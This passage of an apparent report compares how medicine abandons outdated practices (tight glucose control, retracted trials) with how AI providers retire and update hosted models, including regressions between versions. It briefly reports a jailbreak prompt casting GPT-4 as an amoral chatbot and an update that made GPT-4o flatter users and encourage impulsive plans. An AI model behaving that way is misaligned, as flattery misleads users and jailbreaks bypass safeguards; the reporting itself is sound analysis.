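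His worry about acting on early results has some support. Niven looked for practices in adult intensive care that researchers had tested a second time, and found that the new result reversed the old one in 49% of cases. Researchers probably repeat the studies they already doubt, so the figure for all practices is likely lower.

A commenter named Bratzler, whom Wachter called one of the nation's leaders in developing such measures, disputed the charge. The only national measure of blood-sugar control Bratzler knew of applied to heart surgery and set a limit of 200 mg/dL, which is looser than the target in the safer arm of NICE-SUGAR. Bratzler conceded that some private insurers and hospitals had gone further on their own, but said no national programme required tight control.

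Bratzler seems to have been right about the surgical measure. The sepsis campaign is a harder case because, according to Kaukonen and colleagues, its 2004 and 2008 guidelines set a glucose limit of about 150 mg/dL, and it did not raise this to 180 until 2012, three years after NICE-SUGAR. But glucose averaged 144 in the trial's safer arm, so a unit could have met the stricter limit while treating patients much as that arm did. Neither target required anyone to aim for 80 to 110.

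Even a loose blood glucose target can encourage overtreatment. If the target is 200 mg/dL or less, a reading of 60 passes and a reading of 201 fails, although the patient at 60 is in more immediate danger. Staff who want a good score have a reason to aim well below the limit, and the score doesn't penalize them for going too low.

The two also disagreed about pneumonia. Wachter thought that measuring how fast emergency departments gave antibiotics had led to a great many unnecessary prescriptions. Bratzler replied that the only systematic study, covering hundreds of departments, had found no change in prescribing for patients who turned out not to have pneumonia. Claims that a measure has caused harm need evidence as much as claims that it has helped, and in 2009 the critics had mostly anecdotes.

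A customer using an AI model can make the same mistake with software tests. If the tests score a new model by how closely its answers match the old model's, every corrected answer will lower its score. Unlike a hospital, which has to wait for an outside body to change how it is graded, the customer can rewrite its own tests.

### Who wants a practice to end

*De-adopting Low-Value Care* (2020) attributes the survival of poor practices to evidence, eminence and economics. Economics matters in other cases, because spending on low-value care is income for somebody. The article cites estimates that the US government's health insurance agency spends more than $274 million a year on screening people without symptoms for narrowed neck arteries, and $111 million on cervical cancer screening in women over 65.

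Cost alone doesn't explain why the blood sugar protocol stayed in use after NICE-SUGAR, because stopping it would have saved money and nurses' time. Wachter's colleague Mike Gropper found that each test took seven minutes of a nurse's time, and that a nurse with two patients on the protocol spent about two hours of a 12-hour shift on it. Wachter estimated that the protocol required the equivalent of four or five extra nurses around the clock for the hospital's 80 intensive care beds.

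Eminence and professional pride are harder to measure. In *Entrenched practices and other biases*, Montini and Graham (2015) identify historical, economic, professional and social causes of resistance. *Creating value in health by understanding and overcoming resistance to de-innovation* (2015) argues that psychological biases make it harder for doctors to give up a practice than to take one up. Its examples are disputes over breast and prostate cancer screening and tests for sleep disorders. The discomfort of admitting that a treatment was useless, which Norton and Chambers described, is presumably worse when the treatment killed patients, but neither 2015 article tests this in intensive care.

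It is easier to see that no one campaigned for stopping. Professional organisations backed the Leuven trial, and units like the one in Oslo ran training to introduce the new method. Medicine celebrates its innovators and early adopters, including with Nobel Prizes, as *De-Adoption and Un-Diffusion* (Gunderman and Seidenwurm, 2015) points out, but it has no comparable honour for a pharmacist who deletes an old insulin table.

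Choosing Wisely, an American campaign to discourage useless care, has listed almost 600 examples. A large study of its effects appeared about three years after the campaign began. Respectful Insolence's *Choosing Wisely three years on* (2015) answers the question of whether it was working with mostly "not yet". Three years is a short time, as the blog acknowledges. But even with a list, each hospital still has to find the matching line in its own order sets.

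### Why hormone prescriptions fell quickly

In July 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, stopped testing combined oestrogen and progestin in women past the menopause because the harms, including more breast cancers and strokes, outweighed the benefits. This led to the quick drop in hormone prescriptions that the review by Niven and colleagues recorded.

Several differences from tight control probably explain why hormone use fell so quickly. Women taking hormones at home could read about the trial in a newspaper and stop that evening without asking anyone. A patient in intensive care is often sedated and has almost certainly never heard of a blood-sugar target. Hormone users were effectively a group with a personal reason to want the practice to end, which tight control lacked.

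A prescription also runs out, so if each lasts three months, every user and her doctor have to decide again within three months of the news. An intensive care protocol has no expiry date, and new patients get the existing one. The patients change even faster than prescriptions do, since the typical patient in NICE-SUGAR stayed on the trial treatment for about four days, but this makes no difference if nobody reconsiders the protocol.

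A pinned AI model resembles the protocol in this respect. Until its provider retires it, the model handles thousands of new requests every day, and none of them prompts the customer to ask whether that version is still good.

Part of the contrast may come from how researchers measured it. A pharmacy record shows directly whether a woman collected her tablets, while a first-day reading is a poor indication of a unit's policy. A quick fall also doesn't prove that the right women stopped. Some who stopped may have had severe symptoms and a low risk of harm.

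### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

NICE-SUGAR contradicted the Leuven trial, but both remain valid research. A retraction is more drastic because the journal declares that readers should no longer rely on the paper. Ideally, this would remove the trial from medical advice completely.

Guideline committees seldom work from single trials. They use systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question, and these often contain a meta-analysis, which combines the results into a weighted average:

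pooled effect = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

Here y is the effect each trial found and w is the trial's weight, which is larger for more precise trials. Suppose three sound trials find no effect, a fraudulent one finds an effect of −0.8, and all four have equal weight. The pooled effect is −0.2. With 20 sound trials instead of three, it would be about −0.04. A reader who sees only the pooled figure cannot tell that one trial produced all of it.

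In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced this process for the VITALITY project. They found 1,330 retracted randomised trials and searched for every review that had included their data in a meta-analysis. They found 312 of the trials in 847 systematic reviews, then recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials.

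| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| Result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

The percentages account for the same trial appearing in many analyses. About four-fifths of the results kept both their direction and their significance after the retracted trials were removed. Analyses of few trials were more likely to change, as the formula would suggest. The odds of changing direction were 2.6 times as high for analyses with 10 trials as for those with 20 or more.

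A smaller study by Possamai and colleagues found less damage. According to GPnotebook, removing the retracted studies changed the statistical significance of 18 of 173 meta-analyses (about 10%).

Xu and colleagues found 157 guideline documents that had used evidence from the 68 reviews with the most seriously affected results. Of these documents, 89 appeared after 2018. The researchers describe the guidelines as contaminated, which may be too strong. A guideline can cite a review without using the part that was wrong, and the researchers did not count how many recommendations would change.

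A 2006 review of drugs for nausea after surgery combined 19 trials and found patients 36% more likely to feel sick on droperidol than on granisetron. Journals later retracted 16 of the trials, and the other three show no clear difference. A 2014 American guideline did not use that result, but it relied on the review for its statement that the safety of such drugs is well established. All eight trials behind the review's estimate for one side effect, dizziness on droperidol, are now retracted.

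Cases like the dizziness estimate, in which no trials survive, may well account for most of the serious damage. Xu and colleagues counted these analyses as changed in both direction and significance. They found 205 of them, and 218 analyses that changed in both ways, so the two groups probably overlap heavily. The correct conclusion is often that nobody knows, which is hard to put in a guideline.

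The true number of affected guidelines could also be higher than 157, because the search covered only documents in English and left out guidelines that cited a retracted trial directly.

Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38%) appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they included. Some of these may have been in press at the time, but in many cases the reviewers could have found the retraction by looking up each trial in a public database before publishing, and software can do most of that checking.

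The other 62% are a harder problem, because the reviewers did nothing wrong. Half of the retractions came more than 21 months after the trial's publication, and a quarter came after more than seven years. By then a review may have been guiding treatment for years, and a language model may have learned its conclusions. Correcting the review requires somebody to notice the retraction, repeat the analysis and persuade the journal to publish the new result. Even when researchers alerted review authors that they had cited retracted trials, 89% of the reviews were still uncorrected a year later.

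## Hosted models: what happens when a provider retires a version

A hosted AI model should be much easier to withdraw than a kidney equation or a drug library, because its provider runs every copy. Once the provider switches a version off, nobody can keep using an old copy. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states, "Requests to retired models fail."

Providers normally "deprecate" a model before retiring it, meaning they recommend a replacement and set a shutdown date. A deprecated model is therefore a withdrawn default, but providers usually withdraw it for reasons other than a fault. Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity for new ones, so a retirement notice doesn't imply that the old model's answers were wrong.

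### What happens to a request

Suppose a hospital has a program that turns a doctor's notes into a discharge letter. Each request it sends to the model's provider contains the notes, the name of a model, and a key that identifies the hospital's account. The provider's server looks up the name, runs the model it refers to, and sends back a draft.

If the program uses a pinned version, such as claude-opus-4-20250514, the name refers to one fixed set of weights. If it uses an alias, the server looks up which version the alias currently stands for. Google pointed its alias gemini-flash-latest at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. A program using that alias got a different model after each change, without anyone at the hospital changing the code.

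An alias change produces no error, so the hospital will learn of it only if somebody reads the release notes, the program records which version answered, or the letters start to look different. With a pinned version, the hospital usually first learns of the retirement through an email to the account holder. Microsoft, for example, writes to the owners of subscriptions with active deployments. If the account holder has left or has never heard of the letter program, the first sign may be an error message on the retirement date. The doctor who signs the letters probably hears nothing until the program stops.

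A model's undated name can stop working when the provider retires the dated version behind it. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether gpt-5-mini would still work after the dated version shut down. It won't, because OpenAI is shutting down both on 11 December 2026. Anthropic also retires undated names together with the dated ones.

Since October 2026, Google has redirected requests for some deprecated models to newer ones. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, reports that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December, at the newer model's price. This keeps many programs running, but the model name in the customer's code no longer shows which model wrote the answer. By contrast, the code that labels an eGFR result is supposed to change when the formula does.

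A redirected program may also break, because the newer Gemini models reject some settings that Gemini 2.5 accepted and no longer let customers supply the opening words of the model's answer.

Microsoft lets customers with ordinary deployments choose whether to upgrade whenever a new default version appears, only when their current version retires, or never. If they choose never, the deployment stops working when that version retires.

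### How much notice customers get

The table gives the position in late 2026, with one recent example from each provider.

| Provider | Stated notice | Example | Notice in the example | After the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised and image models, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4.1, announced 14 October 2026, ends 14 January 2027 | 92 days | Requests fail |
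| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5, announced 30 September 2026, ended 30 November | 61 days | Requests fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | Date given for each model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, announced 2 November 2026, ended 1 December | 29 days | Another model answers |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, normally 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | GPT-5, released 7 August 2025, ends 6 February 2027 | 18 months | Requests fail or the deployment upgrades |

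OpenAI's timeline for retiring GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o does not match its own policy. Both look like generally available models, which should get six months' notice, but OpenAI is giving customers three. GPT-5 got the full six months. The policy allows a faster timeline when safety or compliance requires it, but OpenAI has not given that as the reason here.

Anthropic now normally gives about the minimum notice before retiring a model. In 2025 it gave 181 days' notice for Claude 2 and 189 for Claude Opus 3. For every retirement date announced since December 2025, it has given 60 to 62 days.

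Google can retire a model within weeks of releasing it. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and was redirecting requests for it by 8 October, eight weeks later. On 15 December it will also start redirecting requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which it called its most capable model in October. On 18 September Google told customers that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available "until further notice". It deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash 45 days later.

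Providers can also postpone a shutdown. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave June 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the model stayed available until December. A customer preparing for the June date asked in *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models* which model to move to, since the successors were still previews. Later, Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* moved an image model's shutdown from 2 October 2026 to 15 March 2027. Extensions help customers who are late to migrate, but those who hurried to meet the first date may take the next one less seriously.

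Even finding the right retirement date can be difficult. In March, Lu (2026, *Clarification on OAI Model Expiration Date*) asked Microsoft why one official page gave 15 April 2026 as the date for GPT-5 when the deployment page gave a different one. By June, Microsoft was giving 6 February 2027. Microsoft also uses "deprecated" in two senses. In its documentation, a "deprecated" model still works for existing customers, but in the status field that software reads, "Deprecated" means the model has already stopped working.

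Some Gemini 2.5 Flash customers reported in *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date* that their requests were failing before the published shutdown date of 16 October 2026. One said their application was completely offline. These forum complaints don't establish whether Google had made a mistake or changed its plans.

Providers can act much faster when they think a model is dangerous. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model in an emergency, with shortened notice, if it finds a security or compliance problem. For a model on the provider's own servers, this is close to a perfect recall, because the provider can switch off every copy at once, which no device manufacturer can do with its units.

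### Sixty-two days for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4, and it did so on 15 June. That gave direct customers 62 days' notice.

Suppose the hospital's discharge-letter program used Opus 4. If a week passes before the right person reads the email, and installing the new version takes two weeks, 41 days remain for testing. The team has to run old cases through the replacement, read the letters, rewrite the instructions where the new model behaves differently, and test again. If a medical board that meets monthly has to approve the change, it may have only one meeting in which to do so.

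Some customers had less time. Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, offers other companies' models inside its own product. Its *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 1 May as the end of Opus 4 on its platform, 17 days after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic's own deadline was 45 days later, so a Snowflake customer who relied on that date would have acted too late.

Make, whose customers build automated workflows from ready-made blocks, kept Anthropic's retirement date but left customers to replace the model themselves. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned that workflows using Opus 4 would fail after that day unless users chose another model, and suggested Opus 4.6.

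Anthropic now recommends Opus 4.8 instead. It evidently updates these recommendations, because the same list gives Opus 4.8 as the replacement for Claude 2, which Anthropic deprecated in January 2025. The updated list is convenient for anyone migrating today, but it doesn't show what Anthropic recommended when it deprecated each model.

A customer who followed Make's suggestion may soon have to move again. Anthropic promises to keep Opus 4.6 available until at least 5 February 2027, less than eight months after it retired Opus 4.

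### One model on several clouds

Other platforms keep serving a model after its developer stops. Anthropic stopped serving Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 19 February 2026, but customers of Amazon's AI service, Bedrock, had until 28 April, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. Anthropic stopped serving the older Claude 3 Haiku on 20 April 2026, but AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists it in three Asian regions until 13 November, almost seven months later.

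They may have paid more to do so. HKU SPACE's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock model lifecycle*, a repost of an Amazon article, describes a period of extended access before a model's final date, when Amazon may change the price and is unlikely to approve requests for more capacity. A higher price gives customers a reason to leave without cutting them off, and nobody tried anything like it with MDRD.

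GPT-4.1 has three retirement dates. Microsoft's schedule for its commercial cloud gave 14 October 2026, OpenAI will retire it from its own service on 14 January 2027, and Microsoft lists it for US government customers until 14 October 2027. The replacement can also vary. When Microsoft retired the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, it moved commercial customers to GPT-5.1 and government customers to GPT-4.1. Two offices running the same model in March could therefore be running models from different generations in April, even though neither chose to switch.

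Customers may have trouble getting access to the replacement to test it before they switch. Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before a retirement, reasonably explaining that an earlier choice might no longer be the best one. Customers who rent reserved capacity can usually test the replacement in their own region only about 30 days before the old model ends, and Microsoft does not upgrade them automatically. Microsoft can also upgrade ordinary deployments to a version that customers could not previously run on that type of deployment in their region. It did this in eight regions when it moved GPT-4o deployments to GPT-5.1, though customers there could have tried GPT-5.1 on Microsoft's global service.

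Sometimes the customer can't use the replacement. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app explains that Google must process the app's Canadian user data in Canada. The recommended Gemini 3 models seemed to run only in the United States, in the European Union or on a global service. The developer knew about the change, accepted it and was willing to do the work, but had no replacement that met the data requirement. Google's email and documentation also gave deadlines four days apart.

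### Vendors, resellers and forgotten programs

A hospital that buys its letter program from a vendor has no account with the model's developer, so it depends on the vendor to pass on the retirement email.

Resellers can make the chain harder to follow. NekroAgent, a small service that relays requests to other companies' models, says in *Model Deprecations & Discontinuations & Redirections* that it redirects old models to newer ones and may start charging the newer model's price without notice. It asks customers to check the page regularly.

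Anthropic lets customers export their usage by key and model, which should reveal most of the programs that staff have forgotten. But a vendor's requests go through the vendor's keys, so they won't appear in the hospital's export. Staff who look only at recent months may also miss a script that runs once a year to summarise complaints.

The script fails the first time somebody runs it after the retirement date, unless the provider has redirected the model's name to another model. The failure is inconvenient, but the hospital learns from it that the program is old. The infusion pump in the storeroom, by contrast, seems to work normally with its old limits.

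### Fine-tunes and embeddings

When a provider stops serving a base model, it usually also stops serving the fine-tunes built on that model. The customer keeps its training examples but has to train another model on them and repeat its tests.

OpenAI is closing that option. In May 2026, it stopped organisations that had never made a fine-tune from creating one on its self-service platform. In July, it did the same to those that had not used a fine-tune in the previous 60 days. Its remaining customers will be able to create new ones until 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and all fine-tunes of it. A hospital that relies on one may have to get the same behaviour from a newer model through written instructions alone.

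Microsoft gives fine-tunes of the same model more time, and plans to keep running them until 14 October 2027, a year after the base model's commercial retirement date. But a customer leaving OpenAI in December 2026 can't simply recreate its fine-tune with Microsoft, because under its schedule Microsoft closed GPT-4.1 training to new customers in October.

Embeddings cause a different problem. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A hospital can compute a vector for each of its guidelines and store them all. When a doctor types a question, the software turns the question into a vector too and looks for the closest guideline. A common measure of closeness is the cosine:

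similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two vectors, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. A value near 1 means a close match.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose the old model represents a guideline on kidney dosing as (0.9, 0.1) and a question about kidney dosing as (1, 0). Their similarity is 0.99, so the search finds the guideline. A new model might work just as well but arrange its numbers differently, representing the same question as (0, 1). The question's similarity to the stored guideline is then only 0.11, so the search misses it.

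The hospital keeps the stored vectors on its own disks, but it can't use them without the model that made them, because the same model has to process every new question. The hospital must recompute all the vectors with the replacement model, which requires the original documents. If it switches the model for questions but doesn't recompute the vectors for the stored guidelines, the software may return the wrong guidelines without producing an error.

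The time users get before a model is retired varies widely. Google gave users of text-embedding-004 on its Gemini API 42 days, from 3 December 2025 to 14 January 2026, but lists the same model as available on its cloud platform until 1 April 2027. Microsoft gives embedding models more time than other models and plans to retire three well-known OpenAI embedding models on 15 April 2027.

Redirecting requests from one embedding model to another would be dangerous unless both arrange their numbers in the same way. When Google redirected a preview embedding model in November 2026, it chose a successor with the same arrangement, so customers had nothing to recompute. A mistaken notice could also create a lot of unnecessary work. *Deprecation notice*, a forum post relaying OpenAI's list of 2026 shutdowns, includes a correction that the embedding model text-embedding-3-small is not being deprecated.

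### The several retirements of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users were attached to the older model and protested, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. Because OpenAI controlled the service centrally, it could withdraw the model immediately and restore it just as easily.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. AI CERTs reports that it announced this on 29 January, so ChatGPT users got 15 days' notice. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, businesses got 91 days' notice before the company ended chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias for the ChatGPT version of the model.

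In February 2026, OpenAI ended API access only to the GPT-4o alias, and pinned versions remained available. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* made the change sound final.

| Where people used GPT-4o | End date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | August 2025, reversed within days |
| ChatGPT, second removal | 13 February 2026 |
| OpenAI API, chatgpt-4o-latest | 17 February 2026 |
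| Microsoft, Standard deployments of the May and August 2024 versions | 31 March 2026, upgraded to GPT-5.1 |
| Microsoft, November 2024 version | 1 October 2026 |
| OpenAI API, August and November 2024 versions | 14 January 2027 |
| Microsoft, fine-tunes of the August 2024 version | 1 October 2027 |

The dates after the second removal from ChatGPT span nearly 20 months. A hospital that read in February 2026 that GPT-4o was gone could still have been using it well into the autumn, through a vendor that ran it on Microsoft's cloud.

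Many hormone therapy users had a personal reason to stop, but the ChatGPT users who protested wanted to keep their default and could complain directly to the one company able to restore it. OpenAI was not withdrawing GPT-4o as an emergency measure, so restoring it was fairly harmless. The same pressure would be more worrying if a provider had withdrawn a popular model because it was unsafe.

### What remains of a retired model

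Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model takes it away from people who value it and from researchers who were studying it or comparing it with others. The company also lists risks to safety and to "model welfare", since an AI system might have interests that matter morally. It has committed to preserving model weights for the long term and hopes to eventually make past models publicly available again.

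That could help with errors discovered later, though it does nothing for a customer whose requests fail today. Suppose the hospital learns in 2027 that letters drafted by Opus 4 sometimes left out a drug. It would want to run test notes through the old model to find out what triggers the mistake. It has been unable to do this on Anthropic's service since June 2026, so it would have to check the letters themselves. Anthropic could still run the test if it has kept the weights. Kidney specialists are better off, since anyone with a calculator can reproduce a result from the 2009 equation.

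### A deadline instead of a long tail

Little is publicly known about how long customers stay on old versions. Providers could measure this exactly, since every request contains a model name, but their retirement pages give dates and no usage figures. No public data is comparable to the remote monitoring data on defibrillators. The best hint comes from Google, which limited Gemini 2.5 to existing users in September 2026, partly to keep enough capacity for "ongoing legacy workflows". This suggests that those workflows still used a significant amount of capacity.

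Shorter notice leaves more customers still using a model when it is retired. Suppose half of the remaining customers leave a deprecated model every 30 days. After 62 days, the notice Anthropic gave for Opus 4, 24% would still be using it. After six months, about 1.5% would. The 30-day figure is invented, and many customers probably wait until the deadline is close, which would leave more of them using the model when it is retired. In a hospital's fleet, pumps that haven't been updated could go on using an old library for a year or more, but customers still using a retired hosted model all have to stop on the same day or switch to a model they haven't tested.

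Retirement by the provider is a great improvement when nobody defends the old default. If laboratories in Rome had relied on a host to calculate the MDRD kidney equation, the host could have ended its use years ago by refusing to calculate it. Retirement also forces customers to practise changing versions. A company that changes models every year has good reason to build a quick way of testing the change, while a laboratory that changes its kidney equation once a decade has little.

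But some delays in medicine served a purpose, such as the eleven months ARUP Laboratories took to adopt the 2021 equation. An organisation that took eleven months to approve a hosted model, counting from the day of its release, would get about seven months' use from a model that lasted 18 months. It would get two months' use from Opus 4, which lasted 13 months counting from the date in its name.

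Testing a new language model should also take longer than testing an equation, because there is no formula to check and the new version can fail on cases the old one handled well. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the answers, speed and cost. It closed its evaluation tool on 30 November 2026, about six weeks before the GPT-4.1 deadline, though it had announced the closure in June and suggested another tool.

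A hospital that can't finish testing the replacement before the shutdown date can put it into service anyway, turn the program off, or try to get more time. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after that date, but Microsoft grants no extensions.

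## When the new version is worse: regressions, staged release and rollback

Slow updates caused most of the trouble in the medical cases, but a fast update can also do harm, because the new version may fail where the old one worked. If manufacturers could have sent the recommended defibrillator settings to every implanted device overnight, they would also have spread the failures that left some patients' fibrillation untreated.

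A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. A new AI model can cause many regressions and still be better on average.

### Forty new errors in a better model

Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which discharged patients need an early follow-up visit. On 1,000 test cases, the old version is right 90% of the time and the new one 92%. The gain of 20 cases could come from 20 corrections and no regressions, or from 60 corrections and 40 regressions:

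| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

A nurse might know exactly which 100 cases the old version gets wrong, perhaps because they all involve transplant patients, and decide those cases herself. None of the old version's errors would then reach a patient. If she keeps this habit after the update, she will accept 40 new wrong answers that she has no reason to doubt and recheck 60 that are now right. A colleague who accepts every answer would see errors fall from 100 to 80. The update would therefore make the careful nurse's decisions worse, at least until she learns the new pattern of errors, even though it helps her less careful colleague.

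Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) drew attention to this problem in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the table, that share is 860 out of 900, or 95.6%.

In a game designed to test this idea, online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Always accepting Marvin's advice would earn nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

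Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers earned more when the updated Marvin made only some of its old errors, such as those on small blue squares. If the update introduced new errors, they did worse than workers who got no update.

With the same payoffs, the nurse would earn $36.00 per 1,000 cases before the update, $28.00 just after it, and $36.80 once she knew the new errors perfectly. If she needed 1,000 cases to learn them, it would take another 10,000 cases to make up the loss. In the game, workers found out after every round whether they had been right. A nurse may wait weeks to learn that a patient needed a visit, or never find out, so she would probably take much longer to adjust.

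Ordinary training doesn't prevent regressions. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The second model was always more accurate overall, but it kept only 40% to 76% of the first one's correct answers. They proposed adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

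A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. In the reported tests, a moderate λ improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but pushing compatibility very high could make the new model worse overall.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known study of changes between language model versions also shows how such changes can be misread. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first draft, one task was to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called this a complete reversal.

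The draft tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers, all of them prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the draft, added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so neither was really checking whether the numbers were prime. The critique distinguishes a model's capabilities, which change little after the expensive first stage of training, from its behaviour, which developers adjust regularly.

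After Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers, the fall in accuracy was from 84.0% to 51.1%. But about two-thirds of the composite numbers in the range they used are divisible by 2 or 5, and the critique had removed these easy numbers from its own test. A program that used the last digit to rule out multiples of 2 and 5, and called everything else prime, would also score about 84%. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the shortcut, but it means the test can't show a loss of mathematical ability.

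The results for code are more useful to anyone planning an update. In March, 52% of GPT-4's answers to 50 programming problems ran and passed their tests without editing, compared with 10% in June. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, despite an instruction to give only the code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% and the March version stayed at 52%. GPT-4 had become better at solving these problems, but software that ran its answers directly would have broken.

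On questions from the US medical licensing exam, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of the answers changed. Together, these figures imply regressions on between 4% and 8% of all the questions. Some of these could be due to chance, because a model may answer the same question differently on another try. When the researchers asked one version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, between 3% and 7% of its answers changed.

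The June version was also harder to misuse. A popular trick prompt, which told the model to play an amoral chatbot, got direct answers to 78% of sensitive questions in March and 31% in June. A company that stayed on the March version to protect its code formatting would also have stayed more vulnerable to this prompt.

This problem continued after 2023. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

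### Sending risky cases back to the old model

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted regressions in updates to small open-weight models released between 2023 and 2025. The table gives some of their results.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Old version right | Of these, new version wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | General knowledge | +2.1 points | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
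| Llama 3 to 3.1 | General knowledge | −0.6 points | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | School mathematics | +3.1 points | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | School mathematics | +12.7 points | 559 | 132 (23.6%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Programming | +18.3 points | 67 | 17 (25.4%) |

In the first row, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on 3,000 questions, with about 428 answers improving and 365 getting worse. The knowledge test was multiple choice, so some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses that the new version did not repeat. These models were also far weaker than the leading models of 2026 and answered without a separate reasoning phase. The percentages may be much lower for a current model, but the table still shows that a change in average accuracy is a poor guide to regressions.

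Sheng and Lu also tested a way of limiting the damage, called selective fallback. The operator keeps both versions running and sends the requests most likely to be regressions back to the old one. In the version that worked best for the Gemma update, the old model first writes an answer to each request. Both models then go through that answer piece by piece, and each gives probabilities for what should come next. At each point, the software measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ, using a quantity called KL divergence:

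KL(p, q) = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

Here w stands for each possible next piece of text, and p and q are the probabilities from the two models. If one model gives two options probabilities of 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.01 when the other gives them 85% and 15%, and 0.37 when the other gives them 50% each. The software averages these values over the whole answer. The operator uses cases with known answers to find which values tend to go with regressions, then ranks new requests by risk. The old model handles the riskiest 10%, and the new model handles the rest.

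This sent 16 of the 164 programming problems to the old model. Doing so fixed five of the 17 regressions but lost two answers the new model had right, for a net gain of three. On two other updates, the same kind of signal produced no net gain. Sheng and Lu also chose the signal after seeing the results, so a real operator would probably do worse.

The method doubles some of the computing work and requires the old model to stay available. It is also a poor choice when the developer has withdrawn the old model as dangerous, because it would send a tenth of all requests back to that model.

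Other methods are used during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists several, including distillation, in which the new model learns partly by imitating the old one. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents a way to protect the categories a classifier already knows when developers add new ones. It warns that the classifier may learn the new categories less well, which is a drawback if they were the reason for the update.

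### How a flattering update passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives all the dates except the last, which is in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

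| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Release begins |
| Friday 25 April | Release complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides the behaviour is unacceptable and, late that night, changes the model's standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | Return to the previous version begins |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users are back on the previous version, with paying users due to follow that day |

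The release took about a day, recognising the problem took two more, and the rollback took roughly another 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time. OpenAI could in principle have restored the old version faster, but it moved gradually to keep the service stable.

The update had passed OpenAI's tests of mathematics, coding, general behaviour and safety, and a small group of users who then tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction, and it had no test for flattery that could block a release.

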